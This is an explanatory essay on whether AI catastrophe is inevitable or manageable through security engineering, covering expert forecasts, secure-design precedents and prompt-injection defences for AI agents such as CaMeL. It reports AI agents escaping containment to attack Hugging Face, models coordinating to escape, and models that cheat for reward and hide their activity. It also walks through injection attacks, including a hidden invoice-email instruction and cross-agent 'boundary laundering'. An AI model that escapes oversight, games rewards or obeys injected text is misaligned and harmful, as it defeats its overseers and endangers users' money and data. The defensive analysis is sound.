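# Can AI risks be managed by security engineering, or are they inevitable?

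## Two separate claims: that AI cannot be stopped and that its harms cannot be prevented

Security engineering is the practice of designing systems to keep working as intended when someone or something acts against them. Engineers developed it for uses such as payment networks and operating systems, and companies now apply it to general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which write software, do research and operate computers. Some people expect it, along with careful training and testing, to keep the dangers of these models small. Others think no amount of engineering will be enough, or that development will continue however large the danger is.

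On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He objected to their pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at essentially every mental task. The same month, Nate Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that the death of everyone on Earth is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like present techniques. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small".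 He also called stopping or pausing development "infeasible".

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" covers two claims in this argument. The first is that the development of more capable AI will continue whatever anyone decides. The second is that serious harm will follow if it does. Neither implies the other. Someone can believe that no government could halt AI but that it will turn out well, or that a halt is possible and everyone will die without one. The first claim has to be judged on evidence about companies, states and treaties, and the second mostly on evidence about how well people can control AI software.

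Forecasts of doom tend to blur these two claims. If p is the probability that someone builds superintelligence and q is the probability of catastrophe if they do, the overall chance of catastrophe by this route is p × q. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of it being built (p = 0.5) and that it would very probably kill everyone (q = 0.9) arrives at 45%. So does someone who is certain it will be built (p = 1) and puts q at 0.45. The first has good reason to work for a ban, while the second would do better to work on reducing q. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gave "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, but we can't tell from that number alone which of these views he had in mind. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, made his condition explicit when he told CBS News that the chance of losing control was well above 50%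 if the world allows "a completely unfettered race".

Most published estimates of the risk are far from inevitability. Researchers at Oxford and Bonn surveyed more than 2,700 AI specialists and reported a 5% chance of human extinction, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Katja Grace, who co-wrote the survey, described the disagreement among specialists as one between 1% and 20%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A 10% chance of extinction would be an appalling risk, but it is still only a likelihood, which leaves plenty of room for engineering to affect the outcome.

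The claim that development will continue has a longer history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it through believers in a coming "Singularity", a point at which technological progress outruns human affairs. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted in 1983 that the Singularity would come, though he was less sure how. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to be first because there was so much to gain. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, went further. He argued that any single technology grows fast and then levels off, but a faster-growing one follows it, so total progress keeps growing exponentially. He called the result humanity's "destiny". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful. He argued that the conclusion follows only if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible, and he thought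 both were likely but not guaranteed.

Fisher and Severini call the first kind of view "strong" and Bostrom's "weak", and the weak version is much easier to defend. An extrapolated curve describes what people have done so far, but it does not show that they could not do otherwise. Neither version establishes that AI will cause harm, since Kurzweil expected the Singularity and welcomed it.

Scholars of the debate sometimes conflate the two claims as well. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms such as bias and surveillance. They conclude that all three camps treat the path of the technology as predetermined. This seems hasty, because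 by their own account MIRI asks for an international halt or strict regulation, which would make little sense if it thought development unstoppable. MIRI treats the harm from AI as near certain, not its development. DAIR, as they describe it, regards AI as something communities can reshape or refuse.

### Four positions, and the people who fit none of them

A person can accept or reject each claim, which gives four possible positions. Amodei holds that nobody can halt development but that builders can keep its harms small. Soares holds that people can halt development but that builders cannot keep its harms small, and he asks why worried companies do not "just stop".

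People can reject both claims whether or not they are alarmed about AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry in a November post to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, and said he strongly believed a good outcome was possible, though not on the "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The post opened with "Superintelligence is arriving", however, so he may not firmly believe it can be avoided. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject both claims without sharing Wang's alarm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They offer this view as a prescription as well as a prediction, which only makes sense if people have a choice.

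It is hard to find anyone who clearly holds the remaining view, that AI cannot be stopped and its harms cannot be prevented. The closest example is secondhand: in *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter of "a feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among the people who create AI. But she added that some of them want an outside force to stop them and feel unable to stop on their own. That belief is about what one company can do alone, and someone who holds it could still think a government could stop them all. Oldenburg and Papyshev attribute "a different fatalism" to some critics of present-day AI, who supposedly think its harms are too deeply embedded for governance to help. But they also say these critics favour regulation and influenced the European AI Act, so the label does not fit well.

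| | Builders can prevent serious harm | Builders cannot prevent serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can stop development** | Build and secure. Amodei: a halt is "infeasible", but the risks can become "very small" | Neither can be prevented. No clear holder; Teslo, in thezvi, reports "inevitability and helplessness" among builders |
| **People can stop development** | Neither is inevitable. Wang, in Common Dreams, on a good future: "I strongly believe this is possible" | Stop because it cannot be secured. Soares: "why not just stop?" |

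Several people are hard to place in this grid. Origo reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%, reasoning that no AI system in use so far has proved fully reliable. Taken literally, that figure commits him to both claims. If p × q is 0.999, then p must be at least 0.999, which leaves almost no chance that people stop in time. If he is instead forecasting what happens once somebody builds superintelligence, he belongs next to Soares.

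OpenAI's leaders take a mixed position on both claims. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Yet the same statement called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. They propose limiting how far AI may exceed people and raising that limit as confidence in safety grows. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) rejects building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) but supports building other kinds of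 AI. His answer to whether AI development can be stopped therefore depends on the kind of AI.

### What "infeasible" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether AI can be stopped comes from using "cannot" in at least four senses. An action may be impossible because a law of nature or logic rules it out. It may be possible but very unlikely. It may require giving up so much that people could do it but would regret it. Or it may be politically blocked, because the people who have the means to do it will not use them.

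The two claims need different replies. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a halt is impossible, and counterexamples exist for short halts by single companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, despite what it called a "real competitive cost".

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), makes a pure version of the cost argument. It argues that recent progress rests on a surge of investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" that would be very hard to end. It treats never developing superintelligence as a worse fate than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy thinks a pause is attainable and opposes one for that very reason, a position that doesn't fit any cell of the grid.

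The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026) treats the obstacle to stopping AI as political. It calls the race dynamics "manufactured" and argues that American voters and their representatives should take control from the companies. In November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked Congress for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. If the obstacle is political, stopping AI is infeasible only because of who currently sits in some legislatures, and elections can change that.

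Amodei mixes the senses when he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. The second and third are reasons not to want a halt. Only the first bears on whether a halt could happen, and it needs a premise from the argument from competition, that rivals would carry on. He also says that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to think safe AI impossible, so he cannot mean that a company is unable to stop. He announced in the same essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called this a substantial concession, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve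 months ahead of Chinese models. The most natural reading of "infeasible" is that nobody could get every serious competitor to stop, and that the losses from stopping alone would be too great.

The same four senses apply to preventing harm, where the two sides are closer than they sound. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can rule out catastrophic failure, and Amodei agrees that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. Both therefore accept that prevention is impossible in the strictest sense. They disagree about how much risk remains and whether it shrinks or grows as models become more capable. Other failures of prevention would be economic or political, as when a known safeguard takes longer than the market allows or when no law requires it. Amodei thinks voluntary measures are insufficient and wants legislation, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

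### The systems and four ways they go wrong

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The first and most expensive stage of making one is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of data and acquires its basic abilities. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission, filters or monitoring. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out tasks in many steps. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's wrong sentence because it can use its tools to do things like delete a database.

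The four risks differ in who does the harm and how. The first is theft of a model's weights, which would give a rival state or a criminal group the results of years of work. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make this harder. The second is that an outsider attacks an AI product and turns an honest customer's AI against them. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in material that the model reads, and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. For example, an assistant that sorts a person's email might open a message telling it to forward every password reset to a stranger, and do so.

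In misuse, the customer is the wrongdoer and the model does what he asks. Amodei's examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Loss of control, which needs no human wrongdoer, occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. The incidents of 2026 meet only the first half of that definition, because the companies could still shut the systems down. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists later disclosures of break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, several of them during security tests.

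"Serious harm is inevitable" means something different for each of these. Somebody will almost certainly trick an AI product into leaking data, but few people would call for a halt to AI because of that. Soares and Yampolskiy are talking about losing control of systems much more capable than today's. How well companies handle theft or prompt injection is therefore only indirect evidence about their claim.

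### Security, safety and alignment

The terms security, safety and alignment overlap in this debate. Security guards against adversaries, and safety guards against accidents. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's public roadmap similarly has separate strands for preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation, for preventing dangerous uses, and for making the model follow the guidance it was trained on, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

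Safety engineers can often assume that failures happen independently, but security engineers have to plan for an adversary who may cause several at once. Suppose a plant has two safety valves, each of which fails once in a thousand uses. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together about once in a million uses. That estimate doesn't hold against a saboteur, who looks for one action that disables both valves and takes it at the worst moment.

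When an AI agent has the wrong aims, an alignment problem becomes a security problem, because the adversary is the system itself, working from inside. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI in July. The agents carried out a chain of attacks to regain internet access and then took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in one weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI. The group stresses that people decided how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do on finding that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. It has an interest in blaming OpenAI's staff, but those decisions were real. Either better alignment or stronger containment would have prevented the escape.

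## The case for building security in from the start

Many people who think AI's dangers are manageable argue from the history of the internet. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023), then chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recalled that in the 1990s the accepted wisdom was that people online would act ethically, and developers gave little thought to security. Criminals and hostile states proved this wrong, and some of the weaknesses they use have existed since the internet began. With AI, she warned, "we cannot rely on our ability to retro-fit security". Bob Flores, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, made the same argument at a conference in Tel Aviv. "We're still trying to catch up on the Internet," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post.

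Retrofitting security is hard because other people have already built on the insecure version. The original email protocol, for example, let a sender claim any address. Engineers later devised ways to check the address, but organisations all over the world already used the system, and the checks help only where mail operators adopt them. Cameron wanted AI developers to avoid this problem by predicting attacks while they could still change the design.

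Testing a finished product can't replace good design either, because nobody can test an AI system in every possible situation. The NCSC's technical director for AI security research, identified only as Kate in Powell's interview for the British computing society BCS, gives this as a reason to make systems secure by design.

People who make this argument generally want AI to spread. Cameron spoke of seizing its opportunities. Vanderbilt University's *Panels explore AI, security and the role of human judgment* (2025) reports that a panel including Michael Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, broadly agreed that the United States must adopt AI more aggressively, with strong ethical safeguards.

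Advocates of building security in from the start do not promise perfect security. Misha Joshi of the software company Red Hat told Business Standard that companies must build security into a product because "no patching will work", but also that attackers would find a way in whatever anyone did. Her company sells the kind of infrastructure she recommends, but her view is common among security engineers, who try to reduce the number of ways in and the damage an intruder can do. Accepting that some attacks will succeed is sensible when the risk is stolen data, since most victims recover, but it is harder when the risk is an irreversible loss of control over AI.

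### What CISA asks of AI developers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) views AI as a type of software. Two of its advisers, Lai and Spring, therefore argue in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that manufacturers should treat their customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life. Products should be secure out of the box, with little or no extra cost or configuration.

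Lai and Spring's specific requests are fairly mundane. Some file formats for AI models can carry program code as well as learned numbers. Developers should make programs that open these files guard against untrusted code, and should write those programs in languages that prevent memory errors. They should give each flaw a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, a public identifier that users can look up to see whether the flaw affects them. They should also list models and training data in a "software bill of materials", an inventory of a product's components. Lai and Spring complain that AI engineers have skipped much of this ordinary practice. They call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, which means shortcuts that save time now but take more work to fix later.

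They accept that some problems would remain. An attacker can alter an image so that a model misreads it, which might hide an object from a security camera. But they think such problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the server can change the model's output without altering the image. This is a good argument about a camera on a badly protected network, but it works less well for AI agents. An attacker who uses prompt injection needs no flaw in the ordinary software, because the agent already has legitimate access to the victim's files or email.

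### Why companies may underinvest in security

One reason companies need a government agency to urge them to build security in early, even if it saves money in the long run, is that buyers can't see it. Someone choosing between two AI assistants can compare their speed and features in an afternoon, but can't tell which will leak data next year. Few buyers will pay extra for a quality they can't check, so a careful seller struggles to recover the cost of security.

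The other difficulty is that much of the loss falls on other people. Suppose a company could spend $1 million to prevent a flaw that would otherwise cause an expected $3 million of damage. If the company bears only $500,000 of that damage, prevention leaves it $500,000 worse off, even though society as a whole gains $2 million. A company that counts only its own costs will release the flawed product.

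When Jen Easterly directed CISA, she blamed "misaligned incentives" of this kind, complaining that the technology industry had put speed to market and features ahead of safety (Reed, 2023). Amodei (2026) similarly warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom among AI companies. Better AI also makes insecure products riskier. Richard Horne, who now heads the NCSC, expects frontier models to make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to exploit (Digital Watch, *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*), though suppliers can use the same models to find the flaws first.

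Legal liability would make companies pay for the damage they cause. In the example above, a company that owed the full $3 million would spend the $1 million. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, noted that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code, and thought that doing so in some industries could make much more rigorous engineering worthwhile. Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability and does not want compliance with AI laws to protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him, and also agrees that liability alone is not enough. No one could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible damage exceeds that amount.

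Governments can use their buying power to require secure software through procurement rules. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would demand mathematical proof that software was correct, and that contractors would then use their new skills on civilian products such as pacemakers. This gets around the first difficulty, that ordinary customers cannot check how secure a product is, because military buyers have the expertise to do so.

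Minimum standards keep careless companies from undercutting careful ones. The UK NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* tells developers to design AI systems for security as well as functionality and performance, and describes plans to turn the accompanying technical specification into a European standard. Such a standard helps only to the extent that companies have to follow it or customers insist on it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) suggests incentives for technologies that can resist AI-driven attacks, so that smaller businesses aren't left behind.

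### Android: fewer flaws after a change of language

Google's Android operating system provides the clearest numerical evidence for secure design. Programs written in the older languages C and C++ can mistakenly read or write memory that they should not, and attackers can use such errors to take control of a device. Automatic checks in memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google (2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years as it moved new development towards memory-safe languages.

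Absolute counts of memory flaws are better evidence than their share of all flaws, which can fall merely because other kinds of flaw become more common. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reported 223 memory flaws in Android in 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024. The projection may have been slightly low, since The Hacker News (2025) later put the number at fewer than 50, but that is still a fall of more than three-quarters.

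*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared the rate of memory vulnerabilities in Rust with that in C and C++. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. An estimate based on one flaw is very imprecise, and people have had less time to look for flaws in the newer code. But even if 50 such flaws turned up, the Rust rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

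Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review, and developers had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Google's engineers did not randomly assign work to each language, but the comparison used changes of similar size and overlapping groups of developers. If the result holds elsewhere, companies have a selfish reason to choose the more secure option, and the market failure is smaller than the example above suggests.

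Android fits poorly with the strongest version of this argument, that security must be built in from the start. It was already a mature product in 2019, and Google made it more secure by changing how people wrote new code while much of the old code stayed in place. Preventing flaws worked very well even though Google started late.

### HACMS: vehicle software with mathematical proofs

The US military research agency DARPA took a more ambitious approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) project, which used formal verification. In formal verification, engineers state precisely what a program must do and then prove that it does so, usually with a proof that a computer can check. The HACMS researchers worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

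DARPA first gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. The attackers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and could seize control of the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors and would ignore any command without the right credentials. After 16 months the attackers got another six weeks with the quadcopter and couldn't break in.

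In the second phase, the researchers installed an unverified camera program, because manufacturers can rarely replace all of their old software. They used seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), to isolate this program from the flight controls. The attackers started with full administrator access to the camera's partition and destroyed the camera program during a flight, but they could not get out of the partition or affect the flying. In the final phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Malware planted by a maintenance worker could not make the helicopter leave that area.

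These results apply under narrow conditions. The attackers could not physically tamper with the vehicles, and the proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years to design and write, while its proof ran to about 480,000 lines and took another eleven person-years.

Like Android, HACMS is evidence both for and against the retrofit argument. Fisher and colleagues describe the second phase as a "cyber-retrofit", comparable to putting an old building on earthquake-resistant foundations. But they advise against trying to verify existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together.

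### How far the precedents apply to a trained model

Both projects worked with properties that engineers could state exactly, such as "this program never reads outside its own memory". Nobody has an equally exact definition of "this model does what its user intended". Programmers also don't write the model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and Cameron admitted that even the creators of language models don't fully know what happens inside them. So programmers have no faulty line to replace, and no complete specification they could use to prove the model correct.

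Correcting a model can also have unintended effects. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, he says, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Google did not face this problem with Android, because memory errors do not become harder to detect when developers try to fix them.

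The precedents apply much better to the ordinary software around a model than to the model itself. The camera program in HACMS is the nearest parallel to an AI agent, because the researchers assumed it was hostile and limited what it could reach. Developers can enforce similar limits on an agent. But the helicopter could fly without its camera program, whereas people use AI agents because their outputs have effects. A geofence can check a helicopter's position against a boundary, but no equally simple check can tell whether an email the agent sends is honest.

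### Amodei's argument from choices

Amodei applies the idea that design determines safety to AI risk as a whole. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, as people sometimes do. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to help defend against carelessly built AI. Earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he called belief in inevitable doom "false and self-fulfilling", although he described the coming passage to powerful AI as "inevitable".

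Amodei also proposes a "Race to the Top" to address the market's failure to reward security. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some applicants just say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic's effort to lead the field pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. The approach can do little to encourage practices that outsiders never see.

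Amodei is right to reject the comparison to rolling dice. In the notation used earlier, q is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence, and there is no reason to think it is the same for careless and careful builders. But q might be 90% for careless builders and 40% for careful ones, in which case it would depend heavily on choices and still be appallingly high. To conclude that the right choices make the risk "very small", Amodei also needs to show that real companies can get q close to zero.

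Mowshowitz describes Amodei's view as the belief that "operational excellence", with a moderate amount of caution, will be enough. His main objection is that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. He grants that bad work can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he has doubts about future systems. In *AI #178*, written after the Hugging Face attack, he argued that better containment would help but would eventually fail unless the models themselves were aligned. He wrote that models have not yet tried very hard to hide what they are doing, and he expects that to change. If he is right, developers will lose the kind of feedback that let Google count Android's flaws and see whether its methods were working.

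Mowshowitz sees no adequate plan for aligning models that surpass people. In *The Curve Bends You*, he describes the industry's approach as aligning current models through careful engineering, then asking them to work out how to align their successors. A mistake in one generation could grow in the next. He considers every plan he knows of worse than handing control to AI, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

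Neither man has experience with superhuman systems, so the evidence does not settle how low q can go. Christiano's estimate shows that one can accept Amodei's premise without accepting his conclusion. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

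## How security is designed into an AI agent

Developers can put an AI agent behind barriers like the one that isolated the helicopter's camera program. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounts inbox, shared files and bank. A clerk types "Pay this month's invoice from Harlow Print", and the agent finds the invoice in the inbox and sends the money.

Now suppose a fraudster posing as Harlow Print emails the same inbox with a new bank account for the invoice. The email also contains a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The clerk would not see that line, but the model receives it with the rest of the email. If the model acts on the email, the company loses both the money and the list, even though the clerk asked for something harmless and nobody broke into any software.

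### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

This is prompt injection. It works because the agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the email into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what should come next. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

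He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, such as in a box meant for a surname. Developers can prevent it with "parameterised queries", which keep the developer's command separate from the typed text, so the database never runs that text as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent that works inside a language model. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or mark where the email begins and ends, and both make attacks harder. But the marks only work if the model follows them, and David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully fixed.

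He therefore advises developers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker doesn't have. Developers should assume that this will happen and work out the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. If the company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

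### What a 99% filter is worth

One defence is to have a second model screen the emails. This filter is a behavioural safeguard, meaning that it relies on a model's training or on a classifier, so it works only with some probability. Suppose it misses 1% of hostile emails. A fraudster can send 100 of them for almost nothing, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

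A second filter helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Both then miss the same email with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts falls to 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. But two filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss similar emails. If the second catches only half of the emails the first misses, the chance is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. If it catches none of them, the chance is 63%, the same as with one filter.

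Even these figures overstate how well filters work, because they are calculated as if each attempt were a random draw, while a real attacker learns from his failures. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that researchers have defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the defence. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

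The alternative to relying on the model to protect itself is an enforced limit, which ordinary software or hardware imposes whatever the model decides. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches, using an AI attacker that kept revising its attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary application code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited such a check because the testers had planted the secrets and knew what to look for. Writing code to recognise a dishonest invoice, for example, is much harder.

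### Limiting what the agent can reach

Before adding any limits, the company needs a threat model, a description of who might attack the agent, what they can do and what they want. Anyone who knows the accounts inbox address can send this model text, and they may want money or files. The company decides to trust the clerk and the bank's software, but not the model's judgement once it has read an email. The threat model doesn't enforce anything by itself, and if the company overlooks a kind of attack, the later steps may not cover it.

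The next step is to give the agent its own identity. Security agencies from five countries recommend this, along with separate cryptographic keys for each agent, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). If the agent used the clerk's login, the bank could not tell the agent's payments from the clerk's, and its records would show the agent's mistakes as the clerk's. With separate keys, the bank can reject any request that lacks the right one. What the agent does with a valid key still depends on the model, so this step alone would not stop the fraud.

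Least privilege limits what the key allows. The company lets the agent read the accounts inbox, invoices and purchase orders, but not the customer list. The bank lets it pay only accounts in a supplier register that the agent can't edit, up to $5,000 a day. Both of the fraudster's demands now fail, because the agent can't open the list and his account isn't in the register. The model can still choose which registered supplier to pay and how much, so a dishonest supplier could try to inflate its invoice.

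In the agencies' example of what happens without such limits, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all that access, and then changes contracts and approves payments. This sets off no alert because the records attribute the actions to a trusted agent. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, since an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. The bank and the file server should instead check every request.

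David C likes an even stricter rule from an online discussion. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't make payments from the company's account, so an agent that had just read a stranger's email couldn't either. This would be very safe, but the agent could no longer pay an emailed invoice unless another component sent the money.

The company should also block all network connections from the agent's computer by default, except those to the mail server, the file store and the bank. If a hostile email causes the model to try to upload purchase orders to a website, the firewall stops the connection. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the agent may send email, an injected prompt can still make it leak data in a plausible message. The company can restrict whom the agent may email, or not let it send email at all.

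### Planning before reading: CaMeL and its successors

In the design described so far, the same model reads the fraudster's email and decides what to do next. Willison (2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email. The privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools, never sees it.

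Google DeepMind researchers developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model writes a short program before anyone opens the email, and a separate interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. For Harlow Print, the program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Harlow Print", subject="invoice")
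invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and bank account", email)
send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The hidden line about the customer list would now have no effect, even if the agent had permission to open the list. It may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that output can only fill in `invoice`. It can't add a fourth line to the program. Engineers use the term control-flow integrity to mean that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan.

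The payment could still go to the false bank account, because the clerk did ask for a payment and the attacker only has to change where it goes. The CaMeL researchers found this flaw in Willison's design. Willison explains that they fixed it by having the interpreter tag each value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from an email inherits the email's tags. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules and can refuse a payment if the account number came from an email. The planner would have to take the number from the supplier register instead.

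The amount is more awkward, because the invoice is the natural place to find it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give a strict rule for payments in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if it comes from a source the system does not trust. The rule therefore forbids any payment in which the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. It would block payment of honest invoices as well as inflated ones. The company could still pay suppliers under this rule by taking the amount from its own purchase order.

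CaMeLoT checks such rules before the agent does anything. It converts the plan into a map of the possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. This lets it enforce rules about order, such as "request approval before any payment". If the checker finds such a path, CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model, which tries to write a better plan. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a cybersecurity agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL's step-by-step checks could not easily express, so the test is weak evidence of how often such plans would arise in practice.

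Dividing work among several agents creates another problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted a hostile instruction. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

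The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, much like a parameterised query. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output.

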